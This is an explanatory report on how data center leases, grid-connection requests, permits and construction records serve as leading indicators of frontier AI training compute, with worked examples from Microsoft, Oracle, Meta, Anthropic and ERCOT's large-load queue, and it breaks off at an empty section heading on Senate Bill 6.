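# Data center leases, power contracts and construction permits as leading indicators of frontier AI compute

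## The steps between a building site and a training run

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of chips for training and running AI models, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. A company that wants to train a much larger model usually needs a larger data center first, which takes years of buying land, securing electricity, obtaining permits and constructing buildings. Much of this work leaves records that outsiders can read, such as deeds, requests to utilities, permit applications and lease commitments in company accounts. Analysts treat these records as leading indicators of frontier compute, the computing capacity available for training the most capable AI models at a given time, because they tend to change before that capacity does.

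In November 2026 the largest known AI data center was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and it reckons that four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven.

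### Megawatts, chips and operations

A data center's IT power is the capacity available to its computing equipment, while its facility power also includes what cooling, lighting and electrical losses need. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and 1.4 for everyone else. Companies more often publish ordinary PUE, which compares energy used over a period and tends to be lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. A headline about a "one-gigawatt data center" (a gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 MW) can refer to either kind of power. At Epoch AI's default ratios, mistaking facility power for IT power overestimates the power available to computing equipment by 20 to 40%.

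Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training compute is the total number of operations, or FLOP, used to train a model.

A site with 100 MW of IT power needs about 120 MW of facility power if a hyperscaler runs it and 140 MW otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.112 million H100e on its 946 MW. At that ratio, the 100 MW site would hold about 118,000 H100e, which would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran together for 100 days at 30% of peak speed. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) lists 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which xAI trained on 80,000 H100s. The choice of chip matters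 a good deal, though. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but only about 818,000 H100e, and at its ratio the same 100 MW would hold just 79,000.

### From land to training run

A large American site that will eventually connect to the grid goes through roughly these steps, which companies overlap wherever they can.

| Step | Who files or reports what | Where an outsider can read it | Rough lead before operation |
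|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Developer records a deed and seeks zoning approval | County land records, planning meetings | Two years or more |
| Power request | Customer applies to the local utility, which informs the grid operator | Grid operators' totals, usually without names | About four years |
| Power contract | Customer and utility sign; customer posts security | Utility filings, often only as totals | As long as the grid works take |
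| Permits | Builder applies for building, water and air permits | State and local permit databases | Roughly the construction time |
| Lease or self-build | Tenant reports signed leases; self-builder reports capital spending | Company accounts | From months to the whole construction time |
| Long-lead equipment | Buyer orders transformers, breakers and turbines | Mostly private; some manufacturers publish backlogs | One and a half to more than four years |
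| Shell | No separate filing needed to see it | Satellite images | One to three years from land clearing |
| Cooling and electrical fit-out | As for the shell | Satellite images | About five months from a finished roof |
| Chips | Chip makers report sales | Quarterly accounts | Three to six months |
| Energization | Utility seeks permission to switch the site on | Grid operators' totals | Close to none |
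| Training run | No routine filing | The developer's own announcements | Follows operation |

Land records come early but rarely name the eventual user. An independent developer typically buys the land through a special purpose entity, finances the purchase and construction, and leases the facility to one or more tenants, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*. The buyer named on the deed may therefore be a company that exists only for that project. *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith, recommends making the purchase conditional on approvals. A developer can therefore have a site under contract without being committed to building there.

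ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, explains in unusual detail how large customers request power in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). Anyone who wants 75 MW or more at one site applies to the local transmission company, giving the peak demand, the desired date and a schedule for reaching full load. The transmission company informs ERCOT and studies whether the network can carry the load. Once ERCOT has approved the studies, the customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, post financial security and give notice to start building the connection. If the customer misses this deadline, ERCOT may begin cancelling the project. The rules have changed since June 2026 under a new procedure called Batch Zero, but customers still submit their forms to the utility, which forwards project information to ERCOT.

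Getting power from the grid is the slow part. "Time to power" is the period from the first request to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. It now averages four years in the United States, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, which takes the average from the property company JLL. Ghosh and colleagues allow 48 to 60 months for a grid connection. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives 18 to 36 months for building a data center and five to ten years for the grid, with ten years for new projects in Amsterdam and Tokyo. These estimates measure slightly different things, but they all indicate that a building can be ready well before the grid is.

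Developers respond by starting without a grid connection. In the design that Ghosh and colleagues propose, small gas turbines and batteries power the first buildings after about 24 months, the main transformer arrives by month 36, and the grid connection follows between months 48 and 60. The grid connection request may then be the oldest record of a site and still be pending when the chips are running. The American Public Power Association notes that a site that never connects would generally fall outside ERCOT's process, so it would leave no such record.

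Electrical equipment can take years to arrive. Ghosh and colleagues put delivery at 9 to 15 months for batteries, 18 to 24 for small gas turbines, 36 to 52 for main substation transformers and 12 to 57 for high-voltage breakers. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports an average US wait of 128 weeks for a large transformer, and three to five years for the biggest units. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes how such waits push developers to order increasingly far ahead. Transformer orders might be an excellent signal because they come early and cost a lot of money, but buyers seldom disclose them.

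Companies obtain permits before and during construction. The approvals cover zoning, power, water and pollutants, and tend to take months, according to ITPro's *The biggest hurdles for data center construction*. Air permit applications are useful to analysts because they usually give the number and size of the backup diesel generators, which nearly every site has. The lease can come before or after the permits. A company that rents will list a signed lease in its accounts as "not yet commenced" until the landlord hands over the building, while a company that builds for itself has no such lease to report.

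Satellites can track construction once it starts. Epoch AI assumes that a data center begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install racks, wiring and network equipment. It postpones its estimate if cooling and power equipment have not appeared by that date. Some builders no longer wait for a finished roof before running chips. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that in 2025 Meta cleared a site in late April, had the first structures up eight weeks later, and ran chips in climate-controlled tents while the permanent buildings were still going up.

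Chips arrive late in the process. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, and Epoch AI assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment. Energization, when a building first receives power, comes with almost no warning. In ERCOT's November 2025 tally, fewer than 1% of the megawatts belonged to projects that had approval to switch on but had not yet done so. After energization, the load rises in steps. How the site is then used is mostly private. The owner can split it among several customers or many jobs, and a training run that lasts weeks or months requires no public notice comparable to a building permit.

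### From first earthworks to a gigawatt

Epoch AI has timed the development of a group of the largest American campuses, from the first visible land clearing or construction until facility power first reaches 1 GW. The times range from just over one year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026). Colossus 2 had the shortest projected time, 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

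When Epoch AI published these durations, some of them included projected dates. The 1 GW threshold also refers to facility power, so a site that has just crossed it has only 700 to 830 MW for computers. Because permits and images arrive at intervals, a campus may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time anyone notices that it has passed 1 GW.

A site can reach a gigawatt in a year or two, even though the average wait for grid power is four years. This is partly because the count starts at land clearing, when the power request may already be years old, and partly because some sites generate power with their own turbines. Epoch AI also includes a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely, so its sample leaves out projects still stuck in a queue. The one-to-two-year range therefore describes how fast a well-supplied project moves after land clearing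 starts, and it is probably too optimistic for a newly announced project.

### Three tests for a signal

Every record in the sequence is judged on how early an outsider can read it, how often the capacity it describes starts operating at about the stated size and date, and how closely the record maps to training compute.

Early signals are valuable when growth is this fast. If the record for site power keeps doubling every ten months, two years' warning covers a fivefold increase. But the earliest signals should also be the least reliable, because developers lose little money by abandoning a project at an early step. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, with $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion for servers and networking, so roughly two thirds of the money buys equipment that arrives near the end. A request for a grid connection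 requires only a fee and some paperwork, and Ghosh and colleagues blame these low entry requirements for the speculative projects in American queues. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, that developers first said would open in 2026. By April it considered about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, likely to do so.

Earlier signs of new compute tend to be weaker evidence than later ones, but there are exceptions. A deposit on a scarce transformer comes early, but it is stronger evidence than most early signs because it is expensive. Construction should be strong evidence, but it does not settle the final size of a campus. OpenAI pulled out of the planned expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites this as a warning that plans can change after building has begun.

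Indicators that appear closer to a data center's opening don't always track training compute more closely. ERCOT's large-load totals include cryptocurrency mines. Data centers often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first, and on-site gas plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the load they serve, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A chip sale comes late and is strong evidence of computing speed, but it may not reveal which building the chips will go to. Even a fully powered site may spend most of its time answering users' questions instead of training models.

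### Who does the watching

Epoch AI publishes its data for free. In early December 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79%). Most of its money comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public data center tracker, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Although Epoch AI is a nonprofit, it has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms, and it holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. Its *Work with our experts* also advertises paid monitoring of individual sites. These ties don't make its estimates wrong, and it discloses the larger contracts.

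The other specialist trackers are businesses. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centers. SynMax checks building sites by satellite every week and sells the results through a platform called Vulcan. It found that projects in 2025 went up five months faster than older planning models assume, which also gives customers a reason to subscribe. Wood Mackenzie is an energy research firm whose forecasts include demand for electrical equipment. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports the firm's projection that data centers' share of that market will grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. Because these firms have paying clients, they have an incentive to be accurate, but also to publicize the forecasts they get right.

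Grid operators such as ERCOT cover their costs through regulated fees and don't sell forecasts. They count requests for power so they can keep the supply reliable, and nobody asks them to estimate how many of the requested megawatts will be used to train models.

Agreement among all these observers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on one another's work. Epoch AI's default values for peak PUE rely partly on a figure from SemiAnalysis, and Ghosh and colleagues take their forecast of American capacity from Epoch AI.

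## Data center leases and what companies disclose about them

A signed lease is usually the first record in which the future user of a data center promises to pay for it. Deeds and grid requests often come from a developer who has no tenant yet. Once a tenant signs, the developer can borrow against the promised rent, so construction often depends on the lease. Lease records don't cover a large part of the AI buildout, because companies such as Amazon often build their own data centers.

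### From letter of intent to handover

A landlord and tenant usually begin with a letter of intent, which sets out the size, rent and timetable but generally doesn't oblige either side to complete the deal. News of these early agreements sometimes leaks. Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Preliminary Leases for Over 1GW of U.S. Data Center Capacity* summarizes reports that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases and was asking Google to guarantee the rent. Lenders like such guarantees because a young company may not survive long enough to pay 20 years of rent. Neither Anthropic nor Google confirmed the guarantee talks.

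A signed lease commits the tenant to pay and the landlord to deliver by a certain date, often one building at a time. "Delivery" means handing over a finished building, which may not contain any chips. At the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage said it would deliver the first of ten buildings in late 2026. Epoch AI didn't expect the whole campus to be complete until the end of 2028.

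A lease commences when the landlord makes the building available to the tenant, regardless of when they signed it. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer from the newsletter Second Order, gives the example of a lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029. That lease commences in 2029, and the landlord receives no rent before then. Large leases often last 10 to 20 years, so a building may house several generations of chips before its lease ends.

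A tenant normally can't leave a signed lease because its plans have changed, though it may be able to leave if the landlord misses a final deadline or the promised power doesn't arrive. Contracts for computing services can be much easier to end. SpaceX's prospectus describes one under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data center clusters, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any moment is under $4 billion.

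Leases vary a lot in how much advance notice they give of new computing capacity. EconoTimes' *Giga Energy Secures About $1 Billion Lease for Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Giga Energy broke ground on a Texas site in July 2026, announced a tenant in November and expected to open in spring 2027. Satellite images could have shown the construction months before the lease became public. Anthropic commits to buildings much earlier. Its stock market filing describes a strategy of securing data center space early and delaying the larger spending on chips, and it secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

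### The note in the accounts

US accounting rules keep a lease off the tenant's balance sheet until it begins. Before then, the company reports it in a note to its accounts, as part of a single total for all such leases. That total is the undiscounted sum of future payments, so it looks large beside the lease liabilities on the balance sheet, which are discounted to present value. At the end of June 2025, Microsoft owed $86.0 billion in future payments on leases that had begun, but it recorded a liability of only $69.0 billion after deducting interest. It had another $92.7 billion of leases that had not begun, before any deduction for interest.

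The note is easy to miss because companies put it in different places. Microsoft puts it below the table of payments on its existing leases, while Meta lists it among its contractual commitments. Amazon gives it one line in a commitments table but splits the amount by year, which is more useful for forecasting than a single total.

Meta's note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun on 31 March 2026, covering data centers, network infrastructure and colocation (space in buildings shared with other tenants). The total was $35.27 billion a year earlier, according to the financial data site OpenCapital, and $278.99 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the technology news site btw.media.

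The table compares Meta with other large tenants. Anthropic's figures come from Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), CoreWeave's from the filings database edgar.tools, and Oracle's from the technology site TechRadar.

| Tenant | Date of total | Leases not yet commenced | Expected start | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
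| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | $329.1 billion | Fiscal 2027 to 2033 | 1 to 20 years | btw.media |
| Anthropic | 30 June 2026 | About $321.4 billion | 2026 to 2028 | 5 years for some chips, 20 for some sites | Global Data Center Hub |
| Meta | 30 June 2026 | $278.99 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Over 1 to 30 years | btw.media |
| Oracle | 30 November 2025 | $248 billion | Fiscal 2026 to 2028 | 15 to 19 years | TechRadar |
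| CoreWeave | 31 December 2025 | $38.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | 5 to 17 years | edgar.tools |

Microsoft's total was about 3.55 times as large as a year before, and Anthropic's had risen from $50.2 billion in only six months. Neither increase equals the value of the leases that the company signed in that time. As btw.media points out, a lease leaves the total when it commences, and the company can also revise or lose leases that it has already counted:

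new total = old total + new leases − leases that commenced − cancellations ± revisions

Companies rarely publish all of these terms, but Meta has disclosed some of its new leases separately. In July 2026 it signed about $68 billion of data center leases, due to start in 2027 and 2028. Sean reports that Meta's total for leases that have not yet started grew by 27.5% that quarter, which implies a rise of about $77 billion, to roughly $356 billion at the end of September. The July leases could account for nearly nine tenths of that rise, though Meta may also have signed other leases that quarter while older ones started and dropped out of the total.

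Not all of these commitments are firm. Some of Microsoft's leases still depend on contractual conditions, and the company doesn't disclose how many. CoreWeave leaves certain arrangements out of its total. The notes are also slightly out of date when they appear. Large US companies have 40 days to file after most quarters, so a lease signed on the first day of a quarter can stay out of the accounts for more than four months.

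Leases can also distort reported capital spending, the number that investors watch most closely. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending, because accountants treat them much like purchases, but excludes operating leases, which accountants treat more like rent. Under one test, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the building's remaining life, and accountants often set the cutoff at 75%. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease on a new building now covers 60% of that life instead of all of it, so it can count as an operating lease and be left out of capital spending.

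Mainly because of this change, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although CFO Dive reports that the company's expectations were otherwise largely unchanged. An analyst who looked only at capital spending could have mistaken the reduction for a $15 billion cut in construction.

### Oracle's leases from commitment to handover

Oracle's accounts show how long it can take for a leased building to come into use. At the end of August 2025, Oracle had about $100 billion of leases that had not started, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Three months later it had $248 billion, and it expected these leases to start between December 2025 and May 2028.

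When a lease commences, the company removes it from the note and records it on the balance sheet at its discounted value. Oracle sold 20-year bonds at 5.875% in September 2025 and 6.55% in February 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*, so 6% is a reasonable interest rate for a rough calculation. At that rate, a 15-year lease with equal yearly payments would be recorded at about 65% of its undiscounted total, and a 19-year lease at about 59%. The full $248 billion would eventually become about $146 to $160 billion of liabilities.

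Very little of the $248 billion in leases had reached Oracle's balance sheet by the end of February 2026. Oracle had $11.5 billion of long-term operating lease liabilities in May 2025 and $16.3 billion in November. PortfolioSavvy's *Operating Lease, Liability, Noncurrent of ORACLE CORP* gives $18.5 billion for February. The $2.2 billion increase in that last quarter is only about 1.5% of what the $248 billion should eventually add. The true share could be higher, since rent payments reduce the liability and any finance leases would be recorded elsewhere. But most of the leases had probably not started because the buildings weren't ready.

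Oracle (2026) reported that it had delivered 850 MW of additional data center capacity in the quarter that ended in August. By then it expected its remaining leases to start between the fall of 2026 and fiscal 2029. The previous range ended a year earlier. New leases with later dates or delays to old ones could explain the change, but Oracle doesn't publish a list of sites that would show which.

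### Landlords, neoclouds and brokers

Landlords' filings can provide details that tenants' totals lack. A small company may have to disclose a single large lease to its investors, while Microsoft can include the same lease in a total of hundreds of billions. Several of these landlords used to mine bitcoin and already had sites with large grid connections. One of them, TeraWulf, reported a 20-year lease of roughly 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Cape Fear Advisors includes it among Anthropic's commitments. An analyst can look for that campus in permits and satellite images, but can't trace a total in Microsoft's accounts to a site in the same way. Delivery can still be late, as it was for CoreWeave's landlord Core Scientific at its site in Denton, Texas.

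Landlords don't always name the tenant. Giga described its tenant only as an American AI cloud provider. Some deals don't appear in filings. Cape Fear Advisors found a CoreWeave contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator.

Neoclouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips, also report a contract backlog, which is revenue from signed contracts for services they have yet to deliver. Cape Fear Advisors put CoreWeave's backlog at $98.8 billion and Oracle's, which comes from a much broader business, at $638 billion. A backlog is evidence that customers want the capacity, but the figure usually doesn't identify them. News reports attribute about $300 billion of Oracle's backlog to OpenAI, but Cape Fear Advisors could not find that figure in Oracle's filings or in either company's statements.

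Adding backlogs to leases would count some capacity twice. If CoreWeave leases a building and sells the computing to Meta, CoreWeave reports the building in its leases and the sale in its backlog, and Meta may report the same deal as a purchase commitment. Meta had $237.67 billion of these commitments in March 2026, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and other infrastructure. Accountants may also disagree on whether a computing contract is a lease or a service. CoreWeave's auditor, Deloitte, called this one of the hardest judgments in its audit.

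Property brokers publish market-wide pre-leasing rates, the share of capacity under construction that tenants have already leased. If tenants have signed for 300 MW of the 400 MW under construction in a city, its pre-leasing rate is 75%. A high rate suggests that developers will finish what they have started, because they already have tenants to pay for it. The rate can drop even while demand is growing if developers begin more buildings without tenants.

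Low vacancy helps explain why large tenants have to sign so early. In the first half of 2026, the main American data center markets had 10.9 GW of capacity and a vacancy rate of 1.4%, according to the broker CBRE (Vincent, 2026). That leaves about 150 MW empty, roughly a seventh of the IT power at New Carlisle. A company that needs hundreds of megawatts in one place therefore has little choice but to lease a building that doesn't exist yet. Broker surveys like this one are less useful for tracking individual frontier sites, because they concentrate on established markets such as Northern Virginia and Atlanta, while some of the largest AI campuses are in places like Abilene.

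### Two totals of about $1.3 trillion

In the fall of 2026, two publications each reported about $1.3 trillion of leases, but they measured different things. Sean added up the latest notes from Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle and got $1,304 billion. This is the amount outstanding at a point in time, so it includes leases from earlier years that had not started and excludes those that had started. It also omits all other tenants, including Anthropic and CoreWeave.

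*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis post from October, counts leases signed since the start of the year. The subtitle gives $1.3 trillion of lease contracts, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion of "binding / non-cancellable" data center leases. The larger number probably includes contracts that a party can still cancel, though the subtitle doesn't define it.

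The lower figure is better for forecasting because it excludes deals that may fall through. It seems plausible because Anthropic's total alone rose by $271 billion in the first half of the year, although some of that was for equipment. Still, SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and uses the leases to defend what it calls an "aggressive" forecast for 2027 and 2028.

### From dollars to megawatts

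Giga's deal is a rare case where the lease's price, capacity and length are all public. The deal covers 60 MW for ten years at about $1 billion, or $1.67 million per megawatt per year. If the five companies in Sean's total paid the same rate, their $1,304 billion would rent 78 GW for ten years, 52 GW for 15 years, 39 GW for 20 years or 26 GW for 30 years. Since leases in the total last from about one to 30 years, the length alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of three or more.

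Annual rent increases add to the problem. If the rent rises by 3% a year, a 20-year lease costs 34% more in total than it would if the rent stayed flat, for the same number of megawatts. Anthropic's filing mentions 20-year power and data center arrangements with annual increases of this kind.

Whether the rent includes chips matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center needs $12 billion of land, buildings and utility works, and $26 billion of servers and networking. A landlord who supplies only the first group and spreads its cost over 15 years has to recover $0.8 billion a year, before interest, running costs and profit. If the landlord also supplies the servers and networking and spreads their cost over five years, that rises to $6 billion a year. A billion dollars of yearly rent could correspond to more than a gigawatt of buildings or to less than 200 MW of working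 computers. Anthropic's total is especially hard to convert into gigawatts because the company leases both chips and buildings.

Some of the lease money has little to do with AI. Microsoft says its leases are "primarily" for data centers, many of which may run ordinary cloud services, and CoreWeave's leases include offices. Even when a lease is clearly for AI chips, the tenant may not be the company that uses them.

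The conversion works better for a company like Oracle, whose leases are similar in length and mostly for data centers. At Giga's rate, $248 billion would rent 9.9 GW for 15 years or 7.8 GW for 19. Epoch AI lists five Stargate sites where Oracle will own the hardware and another company is developing the buildings, with a combined planned facility power of 8.1 GW. That total is within this range if Giga's 60 MW refers to facility power. If it refers to IT power, the right comparison is with roughly 6 GW, and the estimate could be 70% too high. Oracle also has data centers outside Stargate, and one of the five sites, Abilene, was already partly running. A calculation like this can show that Oracle was planning for several gigawatts, but not whether the figure was six or ten.

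### Microsoft's dropped leases in 2025

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two American data center operators. Microsoft had also slowed down in turning "statements of qualifications", preliminary agreements that usually lead to a lease, into signed contracts. In March the analysts reported that Microsoft had abandoned plans for more than 2 GW of capacity in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Many investors took this as a sign that demand for AI computing was falling, and shares in several companies that supply data centers dropped.

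Most of the 2 GW seems to have been at the preliminary stage, when leaving is cheap. The analysts thought Microsoft might have more capacity coming than it needed, but they attributed the retreat largely to its decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work. They also reported that Google and Meta had taken some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing in every region, and that it still planned to spend over $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year.

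Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had predicted that its capacity shortage would ease during the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but in October she told investors, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), the company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that fiscal year and to nearly double its data center footprint within two years. Over the fiscal year, Microsoft added 88 data centers, 31 of them in the final quarter, and its leases not yet commenced rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion.

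TD Cowen's account of what Microsoft had dropped may well have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat one tenant's decision as a measure of the whole market, especially when other tenants were taking over the space. The reports were still useful for predicting where OpenAI would train its models, because they suggested that more of the work would move away from Microsoft.

### The Abilene expansion in 2026

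The original phase of the Stargate campus in Abilene has eight planned buildings with a total facility power of 1.2 GW. Crusoe is building them, Oracle provides the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, but Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the expansion. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* lists financing difficulties, delays in getting power and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs among the reported reasons. Winter weather had also shut down liquid cooling equipment for several days and strained relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. OpenAI may also have wanted to put newer Nvidia chips in other locations.

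According to TechRadar, Sachin Katti of OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that the company had "considered" a larger campus but decided to build the extra capacity elsewhere. That wording suggests OpenAI had not yet firmly committed to the expansion. The original eight buildings went ahead, with some delays.

Reuters reported that Meta might lease the abandoned expansion. Microsoft instead partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site, as Epoch AI reported in April. The planned capacity at Abilene therefore stayed at 2.1 GW, but 0.9 GW of it had a different user.

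A forecaster who had assigned the whole campus to OpenAI needed to subtract 900 MW there, and perhaps add it back once OpenAI chose another site. An estimate of total American capacity hardly needed to change, unless the switch of tenant delayed the opening. If OpenAI also builds the capacity elsewhere, as Katti said it would, the cancelled expansion could increase the national total.

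## Requests for grid connection and signed power contracts

Microsoft gave up most of its abandoned 2025 capacity at a stage when withdrawing cost it little. Requests for grid connection cost even less to abandon, and developers abandon a great many. Journalists and investors still quote the total capacity requested because it is enormous and the requests appear years before anything opens. Signed power contracts add up to far less capacity, but they are much better evidence of what will be built.

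### How a large-load queue works

A large-load queue is the list of big electricity users that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. The utility studies each request before offering a contract, and neither side has promised much until the customer signs.

"Large load" has no standard definition. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists thresholds that range from 10 MW for some connections in the Southwest Power Pool to 75 MW in Texas law. Totals from two regions may therefore count different kinds of customers. Outsiders also often see only a total because, according to Latitude Media, data centers that want a connection don't face the standard disclosure rules that power plants do.

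Joining a queue has usually been easy. The Texas Tribune reports that companies in Texas only had to fill out an information form. A speculator with no tenant and no money for construction could therefore join as easily as Google.

Speculative requests also delayed serious ones. ERCOT's chief executive told Texas senators in the April *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) that under the grid operator's old procedure, a new project could invalidate the studies of every unconnected project in the same part of the network. Engineers then had to redo those studies. Long delays gave serious developers a reason to file early and in several places, which lengthened the queue further.

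Flexential, a data center developer, could once get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. By 2025 it was asking utilities for their plans five to seven years ahead. It told Latitude Media that it often negotiated with several utilities at once to see which could supply power first. Powell and colleagues consider this rational. A data center can serve its users from almost anywhere with power and fast internet, so a developer can request power for the same project in Ohio, Indiana and Texas and build wherever it can get power soonest.

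### Why developers ask too often

Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, told Utility Dive that phantom requests arise because a place in the queue costs less than the developer's expected benefit from it. When places are that cheap, he said, "you'll buy queue positions all day long." As an inequality, a developer should apply when

c < p × V

where c is the cost of a place, p is the chance of using it, and V is what it is worth if used.

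Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW data center and would earn an extra $100 million by getting power on time. Each utility it applies to has an independent 30% chance of delivering power on time, so the first application is worth $30 million. The second helps only if the first fails, which has a 70% chance, so it is worth $21 million. Each further application is worth 70% of the one before.

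If a place in a queue costs $100,000, the developer should file sixteen applications, since the sixteenth is still worth about $142,000. The queues would then contain 4.8 GW of requests for a 0.3 GW building. If a place costs $15 million, or $50,000 per megawatt, the developer should file only two, because the third is worth slightly less than it costs.

The chance to sell a place makes applying more attractive. If an unused place would fetch R, the condition becomes

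c < p × V + (1 − p) × R

A speculator who will never build (p = 0) still has reason to apply whenever R, the gain from reselling the site, is greater than c, the cost of applying. R can be large because land with a promised power date is worth more than the same land without one. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Latitude Media that technology companies are offered the same project several times and take a while to notice.

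Utilities have trouble spotting duplicate requests because each sees only its own queue. Suppose ten developers each plan one 300 MW data center and apply to the same five utilities. Each utility receives ten requests from ten different customers, so none looks like a duplicate. Together the five queues hold 15 GW, although the developers plan only 3 GW. If six of the ten find financing, they build 1.8 GW, or 12% of the capacity requested. An analyst who divided the 15 GW by five to correct for duplicates would still overestimate what gets built by two thirds.

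Estimates of the ratio of grid connection requests to data centers being built are rough. Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that it was "conservatively" five to ten. Powell and colleagues also mention a factor of ten, but they cite the same article. Developers had proposed at least 11 data center campuses near Minneapolis since 2020, but by early 2025 only Meta's was under construction.

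A low cancellation rate is weak evidence that the remaining projects are real, because a developer who has lost interest may leave a request in the queue if keeping it there is free. Customers of one of the largest American utilities canceled nearly 30% of the applications they filed in 2024, according to the utility's software supplier, GridUnity. A public database showed 162 withdrawals among 521 requests since 1996 (31%), but it covers only parts of the country and is missing many withdrawn projects.

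### The queue in Texas

ERCOT's large-load queue has grown faster than the projects in it could plausibly be built. It rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The later figures come from Vegas's April presentation, the July *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), and lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's slides.

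| Date | Requests in ERCOT's queue | Share from data centers | Multiple of record peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | Not given | 0.7 |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 77% | 2.6 |
| Late March 2026 | 410 GW | 87% | 4.8 |
| Late May 2026 | 439 GW | 87% | 5.1 |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | 90% | 5.5 |

ERCOT's queue of requests for large-load grid connections grew by 172 GW in March 2026, according to lli-radar. That is about twice the record peak demand of all ERCOT's customers together, which was 85,508 MW in August 2023. Only weeks earlier, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) had reported a slight fall in the queue because of cancellations. Developers can't have decided to build 172 GW of data centers in a month, so most of the increase must reflect changes in who was filing paperwork.

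By March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW of large loads to switch on and had observed 3,883 MW in operation. The observed figure is slightly high because ERCOT adds up each site's highest consumption to date, even if the sites peaked at different times.

The operating load equals 0.9% of the May queue. This is not a success rate, because most of the requests are recent and are for power in later years, so they haven't had time to succeed or fail. Measuring the success rate would require tracking all the requests from one year until developers had built or dropped the projects.

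Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW of requests nationally and expected customers to commit to about 298 GW, or 28%. That is still well over 200 times the power of the largest AI data center now running.

### What Senate Bill 6 changed

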